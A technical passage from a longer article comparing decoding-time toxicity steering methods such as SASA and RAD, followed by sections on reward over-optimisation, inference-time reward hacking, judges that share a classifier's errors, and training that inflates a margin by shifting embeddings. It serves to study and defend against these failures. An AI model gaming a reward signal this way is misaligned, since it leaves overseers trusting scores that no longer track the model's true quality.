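| Llama-2-7b, non-toxic | 0.143 (6.41) | 0.188 (7.01) | RAD |
| Llama-2-7b, challenging | 0.481 (7.33) | 0.426 (7.20) | SASA |
| Llama-2-7b, AttaQ | 0.264 (10.5) | 0.142 (6.3) | SASA |
| Llama-3.1-8b-Instruct, challenging | 0.408 (7.40) | 0.283 (7.39) | SASA |

RAD does better with the small model and with mild prompts, while SASA does better when a larger model receives challenging prompts. On Llama-2-7b with challenging prompts, the better method also depends on how strongly the model is steered. RAD's output is less toxic at low perplexities, the two are about equal at a perplexity of 7.0, and SASA's is less toxic above that.

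The effect of model size makes sense because RAD uses the same small reward model throughout, whereas SASA's classifier can use the better embeddings of a larger model. Ko and colleagues attribute SASA's larger gap from RAD on GPT-2 partly to weak embeddings.

The effect of the prompts may come from SASA's tendency to steer even when no candidate for the next word is offensive. In one example, the five candidates are "and", "which", "even", "as" and "so". SASA lowers "and" from 58% to about zero and raises "even" from 4% to 99%. RAD would probably predict similar toxicity for such candidates, so it would change their probabilities less. On mild prompts, SASA would then lose fluency at many steps where there was little toxicity to remove.

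On GPT2-Large with non-toxic prompts, SASA reached a lower toxicity than RAD (0.083 compared with 0.114), but at a higher perplexity (12.1 compared with 10.1). Ko and colleagues stopped at β = 500 for both methods, when RAD was still improving. On Llama-2-7b with challenging prompts, raising β from 300 to 500 lowered RAD's toxicity from 0.550 to 0.481, but SASA's only from 0.442 to 0.426. SASA was probably already choosing the candidate with the highest margin at most steps, so a larger β would change little.

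Matching perplexities also changes the paper's comparison with self-debiasing, which uses a prompt to find the words the model would use in toxic text and then makes them less likely. On GPT2-Large with challenging prompts, Ko and colleagues contrast self-debiasing's toxicity score of 0.380 with SASA's 0.267 "at similar perplexity". But self-debiasing's perplexity was 14.3 and SASA's was 15.4, and SASA's toxicity was changing quickly in that range. Interpolating between SASA's settings gives about 0.38 at 14.3, which is a tie. SASA does better at higher perplexities, since self-debiasing reached 0.286 only at a perplexity of 21.6.

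The tables have no error bars, so small differences may be noise. For example, RAD's perplexity on GPT2-Large fell from 7.69 to 7.32 when β rose from 10 to 50, although one would expect it to rise.

### The 2026 re-run

For their 2026 paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, Saglam and Kalogerias re-ran SASA and RAD using IBM's code, with continuations of 20 tokens. They rescored all the outputs with Perspective to avoid mixing scores from different versions of it. Their main experiments used a temperature of 0.1 and three continuations per prompt.

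SASA barely reduced toxicity under these conditions. On GPT-2 Large with the challenging prompts, the unsteered model had an average maximum toxicity of 0.591. SASA scored between 0.579 and 0.587 with β from 50 to 100, while RAD scored between 0.134 and 0.209. SASA's small reductions didn't consistently grow with β over this range, so they may be due to chance.

They also tested three newer models, again with perplexity in brackets:

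| Model | Unsteered | SASA, β = 100 | SASA, β = 500 | RAD, β = 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.591 (4.1) | 0.579 (4.2) | 0.557 (4.2) | 0.209 (5.5) |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.547 (3.4) | 0.522 (3.5) | 0.283 (11.8) | 0.206 (4.3) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.341 (4.3) | 0.331 (4.3) | 0.281 (5.7) | 0.174 (5.2) |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.572 (3.5) | 0.576 (3.6) | 0.546 (6.4) | 0.240 (4.5) |

On the three newer models, RAD at β = 50 gave less toxic and more fluent text than SASA at β = 500. Results on AttaQ and BOLD were similar, though there was less toxicity to remove. On BOLD, SASA at β = 500 slightly raised Llama 3.1-8B's toxicity, from 0.044 to 0.047, and more than doubled its perplexity.

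Saglam and Kalogerias had an interest in promoting their own method, TIDE. It adjusts the vectors that represent the prompt until the Perspective score falls below 0.5, so its toxic rate of 0.3% on GPT-2 Large is unsurprising. When they scored the outputs with Detoxify instead, TIDE did only slightly better than RAD on that model (0.114 against 0.121, where lower is better). But their conflict of interest can't easily explain the gap between RAD and SASA, which both ran from the same code library.

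Results for Toxification Reversal also varied with the set-up. This method gives the model a toxic instruction to find a toxic direction in its hidden states, then moves the hidden states the opposite way. Ko and colleagues found that it lowered GPT2-Large's toxicity on challenging prompts by 12% and raised perplexity to 46. In the re-run, it lowered toxicity by 43%, with a perplexity of 6.6.

### What the temperature explains

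Saglam and Kalogerias attribute SASA's failure to the low temperature, which fits the arithmetic in the section on steering. Ko and colleagues don't state their temperature, but it was presumably 1. An appendix to the re-run supports the explanation for GPT-2 Large by repeating the test at a temperature of 1 with 25 continuations:

| GPT-2 Large, challenging prompts | Original paper | Re-run at temperature 1 |
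|---|---:|---:|
| Unsteered | 0.883 (6.9) | 0.912 (7.7) |
| SASA, β = 50 | 0.545 (11.5) | 0.501 (11.5) |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.433 (13.6) | 0.448 (13.6) |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.681 (7.3) | 0.519 (10.8) |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.596 (7.6) | 0.366 (12.2) |

In the re-run, SASA's toxicity and fluency on GPT-2 Large closely match the original results, so its effect on this model is reproducible. RAD's results don't match, perhaps because the re-run used an optimised version from IBM's library. RAD still did better than SASA in both papers at equal fluency. In the re-run, RAD had a toxicity of 0.401 at a perplexity of 11.3, and SASA had 0.501 at 11.5.

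SASA may have been the only method with almost no effect in the re-run because its top-p filter sometimes leaves only one token to choose from. Ko and colleagues describe RAD as rescoring a fixed number of the most likely tokens, so it would still have alternatives in those cases. If the re-run's default settings followed this pattern, SASA's failure there has more to do with the filter than with the linear classifier. The smaller number of continuations can't explain the difference, because it lowers the average maximum toxicity for every method.

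On Qwen3-4B, SASA lowered average maximum toxicity by only 4% to 5% at a temperature of 1, from 0.589 to between 0.558 and 0.566, so temperature doesn't explain the weak results on this model. RAD was also weak, but it reached 0.481 at β = 100. Both methods had lower perplexity than the unsteered model, although steering text away from a model's preferences would normally raise perplexity. This could happen if only the steered runs used top-p. In that case, top-p alone might account for some of the reduction in toxicity, so even SASA's small improvement is uncertain.

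The low-temperature results for Llama 3.1-8B are also hard to explain this way. If top-p had always left a single token, changing β would have had no effect. But SASA at β = 500 raised perplexity by 81%, so it was clearly changing the text, even though it lowered toxicity by only 5%.

That result suggests that the classifier ranks the candidates badly. It may have been fitted on too few comments. GPT-2 Large has 1,280 coordinates per embedding, Qwen3-4B has 2,560 and Llama 3.1-8B has 4,096, so a sample large enough for GPT-2 could be too small for the others. Another possible cause is the padding error in IBM's code, which affects only tokenizers that pad at the start. Both explanations are guesses, and the quickest way to check them would be to measure each classifier's AUROC on held-out data. A value near 0.5 would mean that the fit had failed, while a high value would suggest a problem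 with unfinished text or the decoding code.

The re-run confirms SASA's gains on GPT-2 Large but doesn't confirm or refute those on larger models, because it left out Llama-2-7b and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B only at a temperature of 0.1. It also measured the running time of RAD and TIDE but not of SASA.

### Long answers, other attributes and newer models

The experiments in both papers covered only toxicity, with continuations of at most 20 tokens and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Neither paper reports human ratings of the outputs. Ko and colleagues say that toxicity can be replaced with another attribute, such as faithfulness, and their formulas allow it, but they don't test this. Guo and colleagues found evidence that a linear score can recognise correct answers, but they used it to choose among finished answers, which is easier than steering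 each token.

Other recent comparisons left out SASA, although they would have been good opportunities to test it. *Detoxification for LLM* compares its method with DExperts, LM-Steer and UniDetox. *DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies answers of up to 300 tokens to adversarial requests, which are closer to what a chatbot has to handle. Its method steers the choice of each token by contrasting the predictions of different layers of the same model. This raised the average share of safe answers from Llama-2-7b-chat from 57.5% to 65.9%. DINM, which edits the model's weights, reached 95.2%, although its text was less fluent. The gap suggests that adversarial requests may be difficult for methods that only adjust token probabilities, but DSCD's results don't show how well a classifier trained on toxic comments would do.

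SASA would select 15 times as many tokens in a 300-token answer as in the published tests, which used 20-token continuations. The extra steps could help it recover from a bad opening or let small losses of fluency accumulate. Scoring such long answers with Perspective would require splitting them, because Hartmann and colleagues report that it scored only the first 501 characters of each text. That is enough for a 20-token continuation but less than half of a typical 300-token answer.

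## How steering by the score goes wrong

The margin only estimates how harmless a text is, and steering can raise it without improving the text. This is easy to miss because the score keeps rising.

### Why selection favours errors

Suppose an answer's margin is the sum of its true quality, X, and an independent error, Z. A high margin can mean that the answer is good or that the classifier overrates it, so choosing the highest margin selects for both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the split when both follow bell curves. Each unit that selection adds to the score raises the true quality by

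Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If quality and error both have variance 1, half of any gain in the margin is error. Best-of-16 then raises the average margin by 2.5 but the average quality by only 1.25.

In this model, quality lags behind the score but never falls. In other cases, quality can fall because the classifier's worst errors are among its highest scores. Suppose the margin measures quality perfectly for ordinary answers, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But one answer in 1,000 keeps repeating the same pleasantry, which gives it a margin of 5 but a true quality of −3.

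| N | Chance of returning a repetitive answer | Average margin | Average quality |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 6% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 256 | 23% | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 1,024 | 64% | 4.4 | −0.8 |

Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. A test on 1,000 random answers would probably include only one or two repetitive ones, so the classifier could pass even if it misjudged them.

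### What the scaling studies measured

Gao and colleagues needed far more labels than they could afford to collect from people, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model took the place of the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the unsteered model, the gold score under best-of-N followed

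R = d · (a − b·d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The peak is at d = a/(2b). For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gold score peaks at a divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 answers, and by 60,000 answers it has lost a third of its gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d · (a − b·log d), and used much more divergence for the same gain. A divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be unsafe for another. SASA can move the output much further than choosing the best of 60,000 answers, and the best-of-N curve doesn't show whether that is too far.

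More labels allow more optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model with Gaussian rewards, the true gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the divergence, M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise this limit. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises that threshold for K by about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-N means sampling about ten times as many answers.

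A test of the effect of M used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. Replacing best-of-N with exponential re-weighting of complete answers, the whole-text version of SASA's rule, gave similar results.

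These studies used fine-tuned reward models, so their constants don't apply to a linear classifier on frozen embeddings. More labels may also help a linear classifier less than a fine-tuned model, since the accuracy of SASA's classifier levelled off at around 500,000 comments.

### Reward hacking during generation

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that as N grows, the expected true reward under best-of-N rises steadily, falls steadily, or reverses direction once. They describe hacking as inevitable, but the theorem also allows steady improvement, so the developer has to measure which pattern applies. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on algebra problems kept falling as an unsuitable reward model chose among more answers.

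A small error among the highest scores is enough to cause harm. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and scored them with a reward that was correct except in the top 5%, where a higher score meant a worse answer. They compared best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of N answers, with a less aggressive method. Once N reached about 50, the less aggressive method gave a true reward 10% higher.

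That method, soft best-of-N, draws one of the N answers at random with probability proportional to exp(λ · margin). Suppose three answers have margins of 1, 2 and 5, and the last one is suspiciously high. Best-of-N always returns it. Soft best-of-N returns it 74% of the time with λ = 0.5 and 50% of the time with λ = 0.2. At λ = 0 each answer is equally likely, which is the best setting if the reward is always misleading.

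Another remedy is to lower the reward of unfamiliar answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-N by using a model's prediction error as a measure of unfamiliarity. SASA's covariance matrix offers a simpler measure, the squared distance

(g − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (g − μ)

where μ is the average embedding of ordinary outputs. For Gaussian embeddings with 4,096 coordinates, this averages about 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90, so a value of 6,000 would be highly unusual. Real embeddings aren't Gaussian, so it is safer to set the limit at, say, the 99th percentile of ordinary outputs, and to ignore a high margin beyond it. Nobody seems to have tested this with SASA.

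SASA's published results don't show toxicity rising again at high β, but one example suggests that quality drops. Its prompt ends just after the speaker admits to having become hypocritical and judgmental. At β = 10, Ko and colleagues get a fluent description of a self-righteous person. At β = 500, the speaker says they judge people for judging others, then repeats it. One example is weak evidence, but it is a reason to check outputs for repetition, which a toxicity score can't detect.

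### Finding the turning point with a second judge

To find where quality peaks, the developer needs a second judge that uses neither the reward model's training data nor its underlying language model. This could be a language model from a different family that scores each text against a written definition. The developer would first check the judge's scores against human ratings.

For best-of-N, one batch of answers is enough to test many values of N. The developer generates S answers to a prompt, sorts them from the lowest margin to the highest, and gets the judge's score for each. If we drew n of them at random, the chance that the answer in position j would have the highest margin is

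C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(S, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The average of the judge's scores, weighted by these chances, estimates the quality of best-of-n. Suppose four answers, in order of margin, have judge scores of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3:

| n | Weights | Expected judge score |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.45 |
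| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.30 |

The best choice here is n = 2. In practice, the developer would average these curves over a few hundred prompts. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm uses the same kind of data to find the best N or λ numerically, and needs the second judge only once, for calibration.

SASA has to generate new text for each β, because changing one token changes everything after it. The developer can generate continuations of the same 200 prompts at β = 0, 10, 50, 100, 300 and 500, then plot the average margin and the judge's score against β. If the margin keeps rising while the judge's score falls, β is too high. The developer should then check the chosen β on new prompts.

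A test over a narrow range can miss the turning point. Wang and colleagues, who proposed energy-based decoding, found that accuracy on problems with known answers changed little between β = 3 and β = 4.5. So β doesn't need precise tuning within that range, but the result doesn't show that higher values are safe.

### A judge too close to the reward

A second judge is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the reward. Suppose the margin is true quality, with a variance of 1, plus two independent errors, each with a variance of 0.5. If the judge shares one of these errors, best-of-16 raises the average margin by 2.5, the judge's score by 1.9 and true quality by 1.25. The judge's score overstates the improvement by half, and scoring more texts won't correct it. If the judge's errors were independent of the reward's, its score would rise by 1.25 on average.

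SASA's evaluation may share its classifier's errors. Ko and colleagues fitted the classifier to comments that Jigsaw had people label, then measured toxicity with Jigsaw's Perspective API. If the classifier and Perspective both overrate the toxicity of harmless sentences about gay people, avoiding those sentences improves both scores. Using Detoxify as the judge doesn't solve the problem, because its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions. To avoid these shared errors, the judge may need different labels as well as a different model.

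Human ratings can reveal mistakes that both systems share. People can also judge whether the continuation still makes sense and whether an insult is an attack or a quotation. A practical test would show raters 200 pairs of steered and unsteered continuations, unlabeled and in random order, and ask separately which is less offensive and which is better written. If raters prefer one version in 60% of the pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, small enough to show a real preference.

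Some of the pairs should come from the texts with the highest margins, because selection concentrates the errors there. The raters should also include people from the groups that the texts mention, since they may otherwise share the blind spots of the people who labelled the training data.

### Suppressed speech

Steering can make a model worse at writing in a minority dialect or about a minority group. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) gave language models prompts in different dialects and prompts that mentioned different groups. In automatic and human evaluations, detoxification reduced the quality of the output, especially on African-American English and on text that mentioned minority identities. Xu and colleagues attribute this to misleading correlations in the toxicity data, such as those described in the section on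 labelling.

The criticised techniques include PPLM, which uses a linear classifier on hidden states. SASA's use of the model's own embeddings is therefore no reason to expect it to avoid the problem, and the SASA paper includes no test for it.

As the section on testing explained, SASA can also favour one harmless word over another, and the effect can be large. Suppose the candidates to follow "My brother is" are "gay", with a probability of 10% and a margin of 1, and "tall", with a probability of 90% and a margin of 1.5. At β = 10, the probability of "gay" falls to about 1%, and at β = 500 it is practically zero. The toxicity score hardly changes, because neither sentence was toxic, so the only visible sign is that the model has almost stopped mentioning gay people.

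To measure this, the developer can take harmless human-written texts and check how steering changes the probability of each word the author used. The average of

log(steered probability / original probability)

over the tokens shows how strongly steering works against the text. For example, if the average is −0.1 per token for texts in standard English and −0.4 for texts in African-American English, steering makes a 20-token passage about 7 times less likely in the first case and 3,000 times less likely in the second. Tokens that top-p excludes need a separate count, because their original probability among the candidates is already zero.

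The remedy is to add harmless examples in the affected dialect, refit the classifier and repeat this measurement. Replacing positive margins with 0, as described in the section on steering, also helps, but only if these texts are already classified as harmless.

### Polite harm and quoted abuse

One of the SASA paper's successful examples shows that text can still be harmful without offensive words. In the prompt, a speaker wants to "destroy" a woman, uses a slur for her and breaks off at "treat her like". The unsteered model repeats the slur. SASA instead completes the threat with "she deserves" and attributes the quotation to a 23-year-old from an air base.

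A word filter can't detect harm expressed in polite language either. Ko and colleagues note that people can build biased statements from neutral words, and that banning words can stop a model from discussing legitimate topics. To discourage polite threats or dangerous instructions, the developer needs a classifier fitted to examples of them and a judge that measures more than toxicity. The examples should include the prompts, since the meaning of a polite answer often depends on the question.

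The opposite mistake is to treat a report of abuse as abuse. Three of the four failure cases in the SASA paper report someone's words: the apology mentioned in the previous section, a description of insults in a newsfeed, and a news story that repeats what a gang shouted. A model that always avoids such text would be less useful to a journalist or to someone describing harassment.

Stronger steering can improve a continuation without removing a quoted swear word. One prompt about a football chant stops after the first letter of a swear word. At β = 10, the model repeats the word several times. At β = 500, it finishes the word once and continues with the news report, which is better, though a word list would flag both versions.

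To test for this mistake, the developer can write 100 pairs of sentences, each pair using the same insult once to attack the reader and once in a news report, and compare the margins. If the reports score as badly as the attacks, the training data probably need more examples of quoted abuse labelled as harmless.

### When the language model changes

Fine-tuning or updating the language model changes its embeddings, but a classifier trained on the old embeddings still runs without an error. The first visible sign of the mismatch may be that steering has become weaker or stronger.

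A classifier can lose only a little accuracy when the language model's embeddings change. Suppose the texts vary equally in every direction and the classifier has an AUROC of 0.92. If the direction that separates the two groups rotates by 35°, the old classifier keeps cos 35°, or 82%, of the separation, and its AUROC falls to 0.88. Tsatsos's classifiers for harmful requests lost even less when he moved them from base models to their successors, although their thresholds needed rechecking. He compared only the original and finished models, so his results don't show how quickly a classifier degrades during fine-tuning, and they may not apply to toxicity.

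A developer can keep about 1,000 labelled texts for checking each new version. There are three things to compare with the old version:

- If the AUROC has fallen, the classifier needs a new fit, with embeddings from the new model.
- If only the average margin has changed, any threshold needs adjusting, but SASA's re-weighting is unaffected.
- If the spread of the margins has changed, the same β steers more or less strongly than before, so it needs a new test.

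Refitting the classifier doesn't require new labels, and embedding a quarter of SASA's original comments should be enough. Until the new classifier has passed its tests, the safest option is to turn steering off or use the old model.

### Training on the score

So far, the score has guided the language model's output without changing the model's weights. If the developer trains the model to raise the score, training can change the classifier's input embeddings instead of improving the text.

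Suppose training adds the same vector to every last-layer hidden state, and this vector raises the margin by 3. If it also raises every token's logit equally, the probabilities stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The model then writes the same text but gets a much better score. This is a particular risk when training follows the gradient of the margin directly through the hidden states. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the rewards of different texts, so adding a constant to every reward gives no direct benefit, but the embeddings can still drift as the weights change.

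One precaution is to compute the reward by running the new model's text through a frozen copy of the original model. Training can then raise the score only by changing the text. Over-optimisation is still possible. It occurred in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the reward models were also separate from the model being trained. In those experiments, a penalty on the KL divergence didn't improve the gold score reached at a given divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

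Some evidence suggests that training on the score can work. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* trained models against linear classifiers of this kind and found that fitting new classifiers afterwards restored high detection accuracy, so the embeddings still contained information about toxicity. But a new classifier can only show how toxic the texts are now, and the developer still needs an independent judge to tell whether training improved the model's writing.
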